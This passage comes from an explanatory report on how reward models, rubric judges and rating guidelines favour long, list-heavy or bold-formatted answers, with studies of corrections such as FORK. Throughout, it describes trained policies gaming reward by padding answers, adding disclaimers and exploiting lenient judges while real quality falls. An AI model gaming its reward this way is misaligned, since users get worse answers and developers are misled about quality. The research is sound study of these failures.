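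An average gap also doesn't show how often the longer reply won. If the size of the length difference doesn't affect which reply wins, an average gap of 16 characters means the longer one won 60% of the time when the two replies typically differ by 80 characters, but only 52.5% when they typically differ by 320. The small average is therefore compatible with Saito and colleagues' finding that the longer reply in Anthropic's data tended to win.

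Pooling different kinds of conversation could also hide a larger preference for long replies. Some of Anthropic's pairs come from requests for help and others from conversations about harmful behaviour, where a brief refusal may be the better reply. A preference for short replies in the second group could partly offset a preference for long ones in the first.

Oprea and Bâra also trained models to predict which text people had chosen. Adding length as a separate input raised their best model's accuracy from 72% to 75%. Adding a score for toxic language raised it to 78%. Length helped predict these choices, but other features helped more.

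### Could guidelines explain the differences?

Longer answers had the largest margin in RLCD, where nobody rated the answers, and the next largest in Stack, where readers voted without a rating guideline. Guideline cues therefore can't have caused either margin. In RLCD, a model told to be unhelpful may well have written short, evasive replies, which would have made the longer reply better in many pairs. On Stack Exchange, an answer with working code and an explanation is likely to be both longer and more useful than a one-line suggestion.

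Longer answers win by smaller margins in the human-labelled datasets. On WebGPT, they won more than half of comparisons but less than 56%, and that margin reflects the combined effect of raters' tastes, their instructions and the real advantages of longer answers. A guideline that favours length could have a larger effect than this margin suggests, because a conciseness clause or a dislike of rambling could have offset it. Some offsetting is likely, since Xu and colleagues found that WebGPT's crowdworkers often cited conciseness as a reason for their choices.

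Comparisons between datasets with different guidelines don't settle the matter either. The guidelines for the human annotators of *CHEEMS* included a clause against excess, and the answers they chose in the training data were 2% longer than the ones they rejected. Anthropic's crowdworkers had hardly any guidance on what counts as helpful, and their chosen texts were also only about 2% longer. But the two projects used different languages, questions and models, and Anthropic's percentage may be too low because its chosen and rejected texts share some of their wording. A clause against excess could have made a large difference in one project and none in the other.

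Even so, a difference of a few percentage points in the labels could matter a great deal later. At λ = 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy turns WebGPT's win rate of 55.7% into odds of about 10 to 1 and RLCD's 63.1% into odds of about 214 to 1. A guideline that raised the win rate from the first figure to the second would multiply the theoretical odds by more than 20.

### Reward models that penalise length

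The reward models that Singhal and colleagues tested are old and small by current standards. *One Bias After Another* examined the same question in 2026 with five reward models, four of them close to the best available. The table shows how often each model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one in the maths test. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words and the concise correct answers 171, while the verbose correct answers were much longer.

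| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, couldn't tell correct from incorrect answers when their lengths were similar. Its 83.7% score on verbose answers came almost entirely from length. The four newer models did much better on concise answers, but making a correct answer wordier often caused them to prefer an incorrect one. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for verbosity, and *One Bias After Another* concludes that this can create the opposite bias.

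A language model produced the test's verbose answers by rewriting the concise ones to be at least two to three times as long, so the newer reward models may have penalised clumsy explanations rather than length. Maths is an unusual case because extra words rarely make a correct solution more correct. On RewardBench2, a broader test set, all five reward models still gave higher scores to longer answers on average. The correlation between length and score was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others.

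Those correlations mix different prompts, and some prompts deserve longer answers than others, so comparing answers to the same prompt is more informative. Across 64 answers to each of 512 general instructions, the five models' correlations between length and reward averaged 0.10 in absolute value. Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 within prompts. The two studies used different prompts and answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that current reward models rely on length far less than those of 2023.

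Biased labels therefore don't always produce a biased reward model. If developers select or correct the data between rating and training, a cue in the guideline may have little effect on the final scores. If the correction goes too far, the reward model could even favour shorter answers despite the cue.

### What correcting for length costs

The simplest corrections remove the statistical link between length and reward, even when the extra length is useful. Bu and colleagues found that two such corrections more than doubled the reward model's failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. A correction that suits someone asking about one pan of leftover rice could also lower the score of the ten-bullet answer that a school kitchen needs.

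A correction can also look successful on average but fail on individual prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* retested a published method that fits a curve to length and reward across many prompts, then subtracts it. The average size of the overall correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among general answers to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models gave higher rewards to shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their length bias before the correction. Subtracting the curve probably removed some of the reward that longer answers had earned on prompts that needed them.

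Penalising length can also shift the pressure on the policy to another trait, such as stated confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small Llama model with a penalty for every token it wrote, running each setting four times. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

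Under a length penalty, a policy can raise its reward by dropping a hedge, even a justified one, because the answer gets shorter and reward models already score hedged answers lower. In *One Bias After Another*, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers reduced the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points.

Developers would miss this shift if they checked only that answers had become shorter and that the reward model still agreed with the labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends training a policy, or at least using the corrected reward model to choose among many answers, and then measuring confidence, flattery and accuracy as well as length. None of the 30 published works it surveyed on correcting reward biases reported enough to rule out such a shift.

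## How "well organised" becomes lists, headings and bold text

A guideline that asks for well-organised answers gives raters a reason to prefer lists, headings and bold text, which they can see before they start reading. Judging whether a paragraph is in a sensible order takes longer, because the rater has to read it and follow the reasoning. Reward models strongly prefer visible structure, but in the one direct comparison people preferred it about as often as the models did, so the evidence that models overrate structure is weaker than the evidence that they overrate length. A few hundred labels can still teach a reward model to favour lists or bold text, and correcting the model for length doesn't always help.

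### The same advice in two layouts

An answer about freezing rice might explain the reasons for its advice:

> Cooked rice is safest if you cool it quickly and freeze it within an hour, because spores of *Bacillus cereus* can survive cooking and grow into bacteria in warm rice. These can produce a toxin that reheating doesn't destroy, so rice left out overnight isn't safe to eat, however thoroughly you reheat it.

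The same advice also fits into six bullets:

- Cool cooked rice quickly and freeze it within an hour
- *Bacillus cereus* spores can survive cooking
- Spores can grow into bacteria in warm rice
- The bacteria can produce a toxin
- Reheating doesn't destroy the toxin
- Throw away rice that has been out overnight

The bullets keep every fact and both instructions but lose the links between them. Without "because", the reader has to work out why the rice should go into the freezer within an hour. Without "so" and the remark about reheating, someone with a pan of last night's rice may not connect the last two bullets, and may reheat the rice thoroughly instead of throwing it away. The list also gives all six items equal weight, although two are instructions and four are reasons.

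A careful writer can keep some of these links, for example by ending the last bullet with "because reheating won't destroy the toxin". A single reason fits in a bullet this way, but a longer chain of reasoning is hard to divide into separate items.

A rater judging which version is better organised can see at a glance that the bulleted version has six distinct points. The rater can credit the paragraph for its order only after noticing that its second sentence builds on the first. A rater following Nvidia's guideline, which favours readable formatting such as lists, could reasonably choose the bullets without noticing what they leave out.

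### Do models like structure more than people do?

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how strongly models prefer structured answers when the content stays the same. They had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Arena, then rewrite each answer to be more structured without changing anything else. Rewriting tends to alter a text in other small ways too, so comparing the rewrite with the original would not have isolated the effect of structure. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the structured answer again to remove the added structure, and compared the two rewrites. They made similar pairs for verbosity, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

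The appendix gives the same prompt for removing structure as for removing flattery. This may be a copying error. If the researchers did use the same prompt for both, the plainer answers may have kept some of their structure, so the pairs may have differed less than intended.

Four reward models scored the more structured answer higher in 89.5% of pairs and the more verbose answer higher in 60.1%. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority view was used. People preferred the structured answer about as often as the reward models did but preferred the verbose answer only 33.7% of the time, so by this measure the models overrated verbosity but not structure.

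The instruction to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers may have affected this result by drawing participants' attention to layout. The study had no version without this cue. Participants also had to justify each choice, and pointing to a list is an easy way to do that. The answers were meant to differ only in structure, so participants had little else to base a choice on.

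Reward models and people can also prefer structure equally often but in different pairs. They disagreed on 12.6% of pairs, compared with about 19% if both had picked the structured answer 89.5% of the time regardless of the question. The reward models were therefore only somewhat better than chance at identifying the questions for which people wanted the plainer answer.

### Counterexamples that went too far

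To find out where the preference came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the four reward models. When only one answer in a pair was a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. Some of those lists probably won because the user had asked for one. The labels also come from several datasets, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of any single guideline.

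The researchers then tried to reduce the preference by adding counterexamples. For pairs in which neither answer was a list, they had GPT-4o add structure to the rejected answer and kept it labelled as rejected. They trained the reward models further on 750 of these pairs and 250 ordinary examples from Arena. They treated verbosity in much the same way, using 1,000 pairs in which the rejected answer was wordier.

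The verbosity training lowered the models' preference for the wordier answer by about 15 percentage points, which brought them closer to people's preferences. The structure training lowered their preference for structured answers by ten points, but their disagreement with people on the structure pairs rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The sample was small, and the true change could have been anywhere from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 15. Neither correction noticeably changed the models' scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

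The structured answer lost in every counterexample, so the models could have learned that structure is a sign of a worse answer. The training data included no matching pairs in which structured steps beat the same steps in a paragraph. Adding such pairs might work better, but someone would first have to decide which questions call for structure.

### How few labels it takes

In an earlier paper, *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues measured how many labels it takes to create a preference for formatting. They started with about 72,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers, and removed every pair containing the format they were studying. They then added a small number of pairs in which the answers were identical except that the preferred one had bold text or a list. The table shows how often a reward model trained on this data chose the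 formatted version of an otherwise identical answer.

| Share of added pairs | Chose bold text | Chose a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not tested alone | 79.5% |

In this dataset, 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. Lists needed even fewer, since 100 pairs or less produced most of the shift.

These pairs isolated formatting much more cleanly than ordinary labels do, because it was the only difference between the answers and the formatted answer always won. But a guideline such as Nvidia's, which lets raters use formatting to choose between two correct answers, can produce similar labels. Raters might use such a rule for only a small proportion of their choices, but nearly all of those choices would favour formatting. Zhang and colleagues constructed their pairs artificially, so they didn't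 test whether real raters' labels have the same effect.

Policies trained with these reward models used bold text and lists in more answers, even when the reward model had been trained on the filtered data. Formatting increased further when training ran in several rounds, with the reward model scoring new answers from the updated policy each time. A policy can add bold text to almost any answer, which is much easier than improving the content.

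LLM judges have this preference too. When Zhang and colleagues removed the formatting from 200 answers with bold text and 200 with lists, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the formatted version 89.5% of the time for bold text and about 76% of the time for lists. In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers that gave the same length for a building's shadow. It preferred the more rigorous answer until the researchers bolded key phrases in the other one, then switched.

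The wording of a judge's instructions may affect how strongly it favours formatted answers. In both human and GPT-4 labels, the chosen answers tended to contain more bold text and lists, but the difference was smaller in UltraFeedback. In that dataset, GPT-4 scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the answer with the higher average won. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring these qualities first reduces the influence of formatting compared with making a single overall judgment. However, UltraFeedback also used different questions and answers from the other datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the instructions.

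### When people choose the plainer answer

People don't always vote for more formatting. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test set called Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 Arena votes in which the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and had at least as much Markdown formatting. They included only votes with a clear winner on English prompts that didn't involve code.

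Five reward models agreed with these votes 32.8% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%. All but one did clearly worse than chance. But the researchers selected only votes against the longer answer, so a reward model that had correctly learned that longer answers usually win would also do badly. The selection also doesn't show how common such votes are. And the longer answer could have the same amount of formatting as the shorter one, so some of these votes reflect a dislike of length alone.

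Liu and colleagues then adjusted the reward models without retraining them. For each of seven traits, including length, verbosity and formatting, they found a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracked the trait and reduced its influence on the final score. Their method used the answers and the original scores, but not the votes, to select which traits to correct. Agreement with the votes rose to 50.8%.

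A correction of this kind can also affect the answers users get. Training the small model Qwen3-4B with one of the original reward models lengthened its answers from 274 to 331 words, while training it with the corrected version lengthened them to only 285. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 74% of the first group unnecessarily verbose and 58% of the second, compared with 53% before training. It also rated the second group slightly higher for quality, under instructions not to raise the score for bullets, headers or length by themselves. Liu and colleagues don't report how much formatting the answers contained, so the correction may not have reduced it.

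### When structure helps the reader

Numbered steps help someone who has to do something between them, such as cooling rice before portioning it. A table helps a reader compare options on the same points, such as how long rice keeps in the fridge and in the freezer. Headings and bullets suit reference material, because kitchen staff who need the rule on reheating can find it without reading the rest. Some requests also call for a list. Zhang and colleagues use one of these, a request for five countries that start with S, as an example of the preference for lists.

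Paragraphs usually suit an explanation better than lists if its parts depend on one another. An answer that fits into one or two sentences needs no formatting.

How often a reward model should prefer the structured version therefore depends on the questions. When two answers differ only in formatting, Zhang and colleagues treat any departure from 50% as bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare the model with people, who preferred the structured version nearly nine times in ten. A reward model with no bias by the first standard would choose the structured version about 40 percentage points less often than those people did.

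Readers may like a layout that doesn't help them, so asking raters which version they prefer can't settle which standard is better. A more direct test would be to give each person one of the two versions of the rice advice and ask whether last night's rice is safe after thorough reheating. If more people answered correctly after reading the paragraph, it would be a mistake to prefer the bullets, even if most raters did. None of these studies tested readers' understanding in this way.

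### Separating formatting from length

Formatting and length often increase together, but they don't have to. The bulleted rice advice is 43 words long and the paragraph version is 51, so a penalty for length would favour the bullets.

Researchers need to count formatting to study it separately. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) count the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown, as well as blank lines between paragraphs, exclamation marks and characters. They leave lists to future work, so an answer with ten bullets but no bold text would get a bold-text count of zero despite its formatting.

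They used several reward models to choose the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained Google's Gemma 2 on those choices. The table shows the average length of its answers to the MT-Bench questions and the average number of bold marks in them. Each bold phrase normally has two marks. The last column divides the average number of marks by the average length.

| Reward model used for the labels | Characters | Bold marks | Bold marks per 1,000 characters |
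|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 1,323 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| GRM | 1,538 | 21.2 | 13.8 |
| GRM with a length penalty | 1,194 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| GRM with the new correction | 1,511 | 20.1 | 13.3 |
| FsfairX | 1,612 | 18.6 | 11.6 |
| FsfairX with a length penalty | 1,346 | 15.3 | 11.3 |
| FsfairX with the new correction | 1,611 | 18.4 | 11.4 |

With GRM as the reward model, bold text increased faster than length. Adding a length penalty made the answers shorter than they were before training, but they still contained more bold text than before. With FsfairX, bold text increased roughly in line with length, and the length penalty removed most of the increase in both. Whether a developer can reduce bold text by penalising length therefore depends on the reward model.

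The new correction finds neurons whose activity tracks one of the counted features and holds that activity at its typical level while the reward model scores an answer. It reduced bold text only slightly, by about one mark per answer with GRM and a quarter of a mark with FsfairX.

A reward model can also have almost no preference for length and still prefer bold text. Shinoda and colleagues tested a much larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, on the same task of choosing the best and worst of five answers. When those two answers differed in length, the one it ranked best was longer 51% of the time. When they differed in the amount of bold text, the one it ranked best had more 67% of the time. Some of those answers may have been better for other reasons, but a developer who checked only for length bias would have missed this pattern.

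Removing formatted answers from the training data is practical only if there are few of them. Bold text appeared in fewer than 2% of the answers in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, but lists were about 20 times as common. Deleting every pair with either format removed 57% of their data. They also trained a reward model to produce two scores, one meant to reflect quality and one meant to capture the effect of formatting, so that they could ignore the formatting score. The table compares both approaches with ordinary training. Accuracy is the simple average of four RewardBench categories.

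| Training method | Chose bold text | Chose a list | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |

Both methods nearly eliminated the preference for formatting, but only the two-score method did so without losing accuracy. The researchers left out test pairs in which only one answer had the formatting, so the accuracy figures don't show whether either method would wrongly reject a useful list.

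Corrections also have to target each format separately. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Arena's operators treat length, headings, lists and bold text as separate factors when they adjust its rankings for style.

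## Rubrics that score what an answer contains

Rubrics turn a guideline's wording directly into reward. For each prompt, a developer writes a list of criteria or has a language model write one, and an LLM judge checks every answer against it during training. Most criteria in the rubrics researchers have examined require an answer to include something. Small models trained on medical rubrics came to write answers about three to four times as long. In the one direct test, adding a criterion against padding made little difference, while checking whether each sentence was needed removed most of the extra length. The evidence that the longer answers are worse comes mainly from the judgments of other language models, which depend heavily on the instructions those models are given.

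### How a criterion becomes reward

The usual reward is weighted coverage, the share of the rubric's total weight that an answer earns:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_m s_m) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_m)

Here w₁ is the weight of the first criterion, and s₁ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Some rubrics also list faults with negative weights, so an answer loses points for each fault the judge finds.

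A rubric for "Can I freeze cooked rice?" might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Two sentences | Ten bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that cooked rice can be frozen | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says to cool it quickly and freeze it within an hour | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says to reheat it until piping hot | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns against reheating it more than once | 3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions that *Bacillus cereus* spores can survive cooking | 2 | No | Yes |
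| Contains no irrelevant advice | 1 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **75%** | **95%** |

The ten-bullet answer fails the last criterion because of the bullet about takeaway rice, but it loses only one point for that and gains five for the extra content. Under this rubric, an extra sentence is more likely to gain points than to lose them, even though no criterion requires a long answer.

A rubric judge is given the criteria for a good answer, whereas a reward model has to infer them from preference labels. The policy, however, usually doesn't see the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an untrained model earned about 25% of the available reward on medical prompts, but about 75% when its instructions included the criteria. A policy that can't see the criteria may score higher by mentioning anything that might be among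 them.

### What the criteria ask for

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had a language model classify 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts from RubricHub, a public dataset of machine-generated rubrics. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding something, carried 8.6%, and the rest of the weight belonged to criteria that fitted neither group.

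Nearly half of the total weight went to specific statements, such as how blood plasma changes during pregnancy. Another 18% went to lists ("Lists at least three symptoms of X") and 8% to safety disclaimers. The presence-based group also includes style criteria, which had 11% of the weight. Some of these, such as using clear language without jargon, needn't make an answer longer. Even without the style criteria, about 79% of the weight went to content that takes words to supply.

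The imbalance is smaller in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle 5,000 health conversations. In its physician-written rubrics, presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of the weight and absence-based criteria carry 22.5%. Part of the difference arises because HealthBench deducts points for particular faults.

In rubrics, as in rating guidelines, missing content is easier to name than excess. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can hardly list every way an answer could be bloated, misleading or irrelevant.

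### Longer answers, lower marks

Mahmoud and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical prompts with these rubrics. The judge during training was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with stronger models on 92% of criteria. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The model met 42.5% of the presence-based criteria, up from 27.6%, while its score on the absence-based ones fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, perhaps because a model can add one without knowing much about the question.

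Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
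| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The safety rating fell slightly, despite all the added disclaimers.

The same training had milder effects on HealthBench prompts, where answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters and the overall rating fell by 0.24 points.

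Mahmoud and colleagues say that their evidence linking presence-based criteria to length is correlational. They followed each prompt through training and found that answers meeting more presence-based criteria were also longer (a correlation of 0.53), while absence-based criteria had no relation to length. Answers that met more presence-based criteria also contained more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims, so they may have had more errors only because they made more claims. To test whether the balance of criteria caused the growth, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest training models on rubrics with different balances. They also trained only one model in each setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

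### A lenient judge makes answers longer

The rubric can't be the only cause of the growth in length, because the choice of judge also affected it. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced the training judge with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length instead of 2.8 times, and science answers grew to 2.4 times instead of 1.6. The criteria were the same, but GPT-4o-mini more often gave credit when stronger models did not. For example, it might accept a broad mention of a topic when the criterion required a precise claim.

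A deletion test in *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) shows how little content a judge may require to give credit. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that met it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%.

Vague wording makes this mistake more likely. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a heart procedure. A criterion that the answer "considers the patient's location" could reward a remark that guidelines vary by region. That remark clearly wouldn't meet a criterion that requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. Precise criteria may therefore discourage some filler even if they never mention length.

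### How the points add up

When a rubric adds up points, an answer can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this by making small edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Adding a specific medical term without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

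The researchers then trained the small model Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, and its answers became four times as long. One trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters. The reply failed both of the criteria physicians had written for the case, one of which was that it should not bury the referral in verbose text.

Across many such cases, the model's coverage of detailed HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1 points. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. Cutting the answers by 42% recovered almost none of this loss, so the problem was not just too much text.

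Changing how the points were added helped more. The researchers kept the wording of the criteria but sorted them into groups, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. An answer that named one item but missed the rest of its group no longer earned points for that item. This change recovered about a third of the loss.

Their full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the separate criteria to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. That is still well below the untrained model's 54.1, but the reply about the baby's fever shrank to 5,300 characters and met both criteria. A rubric's effect thus depends on both its wording and the scoring formula.

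### Adding a criterion against padding

The obvious remedy is a criterion that penalises padding, like the conciseness clauses in guidelines for raters. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes an early version. Models trained on checklists written for individual prompts sometimes gave a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added one requirement to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight of 100. The answer must address the request directly, "without excessive or off-topic information not necessary for addressing the user's instruction", and its tone must fit the context.

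Some of their checklists already discouraged excess. One, for a question about how dyspraxia affects people who command fire crews, has five criteria with a total weight of 420. Two of them, worth 150, reward an answer for being concise and free of irrelevant information. That is about 36% of the weight, compared with 8.6% in RubricHub. The method for writing the checklists may have helped. A language model looked at answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail, and it is more likely to list rambling as a fault when one of those answers rambles.

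The trained model, also based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved on tests of general questions, and length or style doesn't seem to explain the gains. Its score on Arena-Hard, which uses real users' prompts, rose from 51.3 to 54.6, and it rose more after an adjustment for style, from 42.8 to 48.4. However, the researchers don't report a version without the added requirement, so the requirement may have contributed little.

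Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of remedy in *Eat Your Precision*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts, once with ordinary rubrics and once with two general criteria added to every rubric. One criterion required that "every part is needed, with nothing repeated, padded, tangential", and the other required every claim to be correct. The untrained model's answers averaged 2,432 characters. The average rose to 9,195 after training with ordinary rubrics, and still rose to 8,457 with the two added criteria.

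One reply shows how answers of this length can repeat themselves. A user asked whether allergies could cause a cough and whether there was a medicine for it. The model trained on ordinary rubrics answered, wished the user well, signed off as "Qwen", and then started again under new headings. It recommended the same three antihistamines four times. Answers this long were probably close to the 2,000-token limit and might have been even longer without it.

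The added criteria may have done so little because they made up a small share of the reward. RubricHub's rubrics average about 26 criteria per prompt, so with equal weights two more would determine only about 7% of it. The training method may also matter. It has the model write 16 answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 16 contain some padding, they all fail the criterion, so it doesn't favour the least padded one. The checklist researchers had their judge score each criterion from 0 to 100, so an answer with slightly less padding could score slightly higher. Ryu and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

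They did try increasing the weights of absence-based criteria. Answers still averaged 9,106 characters, so giving existing prohibitions more weight wasn't enough either.

### Checking every sentence

Ryu and colleagues argue that coverage measures only recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer includes. Their reward, called FORK, adds precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both needed and correct. It combines them as follows, with P for precision and R for recall:

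F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

If β is 1, precision and recall count equally, and the result is called F1. A larger β gives more weight to recall.

Suppose that answer A meets 60% of a rubric and needs all of its sentences. Answer B meets 80%, but only 40% of its sentences are needed. All of the claims are correct. Coverage prefers B, by 0.80 to 0.60. F1 prefers A:

- A: 2 × 1 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75
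- B: 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.53

Changing β can reverse this result. At β = 2, B scores higher, at 0.67 to 0.65, so a developer still has to decide how much padding to accept in return for wider coverage.

A language model decides which sentences are needed by first matching the answer's sentences to the criteria they help to meet. Each criterion the answer meets is worth one point of credit, split equally among the sentences that help to meet it. If one sentence says to cool the rice quickly, it gets the whole point, but if three say so, each gets a third. A sentence can get credit from several criteria. The model then sets a minimum credit for each answer and counts sentences below it as unneeded. Repetition therefore lowers precision even when every repeated sentence is true.

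The table shows results on the medical prompts. GPT-5.4 judged how often each trained model's answer beat the untrained model's, without seeing the rubric.

| Reward | Average characters | Rubric coverage | Beat the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 2,432 | 22.6% | – |
| Standard coverage | 9,195 | 35.7% | 3.1% |
| Coverage with two general criteria | 8,457 | 37.6% | 4.3% |
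| Coverage with heavier absence-based criteria | 9,106 | 36.4% | 8.5% |
| Coverage with criteria added during training (OnlineRubrics) | 8,736 | 38.7% | 10.6% |
| Judge's overall preference | 3,584 | 27.5% | 65.4% |
| F1, general criteria for each sentence | 4,312 | 33.8% | 44.0% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 3,533 | 32.5% | 68.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, FORK raised the win rate from 10.6% to 68.0%, but 10.6% was the win rate of the best coverage method. The standard coverage reward won only 3.1% of comparisons.

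The most useful comparison is between the two versions with general criteria, which both require content to be necessary and correct. Answers averaged 8,457 characters when the judge applied those criteria once to the whole answer, and 4,312 when it applied them to each sentence and combined the result with coverage. The two versions aren't worded identically, but the large difference in length suggests that a conciseness criterion works much better if every unneeded sentence lowers the score.

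Coverage was about three percentage points lower with FORK at β = 1 than with the standard reward. At β = 1.25 it was no lower, and answers were still less than half as long. The benefits were smaller in science, where the standard reward lengthened answers from 2,673 to 4,453 characters and FORK at β = 1.25 lengthened them to 3,038.

FORK still relies on the rubric to define what is needed, because it removes text that earns no points. If the rubric for freezing rice had a criterion about takeaways, FORK would count that bullet as necessary. It could also count the useful warning about reheating rice twice as padding if the rubric left it out.

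Other rewards deal with length more directly. Fan and Yoon multiply their rubric reward by a factor that depends on the lowest of three scores, for relevance, coherence and concision, so a badly padded answer can lose up to half its reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) combines a rubric reward with a length penalty for a model that reasons about sound. The penalty kept response length steady, whereas without it responses kept growing until training became unstable.

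A reward can also make answers too short. In the audio experiment, training without the rubric reward or the length penalty shrank responses almost to nothing. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out that a reward that only punishes unsupported claims gives the model no reason to cover more of what the user asked for. Rewarding precision alone would have the same weakness, because an answer with a single correct and necessary sentence can score 100%.

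### Can the judges be trusted on length?

The instructions given to judges without the rubric may have contributed to the 78.4% preference for the original model. Language models made most of these judgments, and they usually prefer longer answers, which should have helped the models trained on rubrics. But under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, judges without the rubric had to score conciseness before giving an overall score. They also had to score an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong" below a shorter, fully accurate one.

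Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions for their main results, then repeated some of the comparisons on the same trained models with a different judge prompt. The last two rows of the table show versions of F1 that measure precision using criteria written for each prompt, either before or during training.

| Reward | Average characters | Win rate, first judge prompt | Win rate, second judge prompt |
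|---|---|---|---|
| FORK, β = 1 | 3,533 | 68.0% | 84.8% |
| Judge's overall preference | 3,584 | 65.4% | 80.8% |
| F1, general criteria for each sentence | 4,312 | 44.0% | 84.6% |
| F1, criteria written before training | 6,748 | 20.7% | 88.6% |
| F1, criteria written during training | 6,699 | 14.3% | 65.2% |

Ryu and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that FORK does well under either prompt. But the models with the longest answers gained most from the change of prompt. One of them lost four in five comparisons under the first prompt and won nearly nine in ten under the second. This is some of the clearest evidence that a judge's instructions can decide whether longer answers win. The prompts may differ in more than what they say about length, so the results don't show which words mattered.

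The second test didn't include the models trained on coverage alone, so their win rates of 3% to 11%, like the result for Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model, could be much higher with another prompt.

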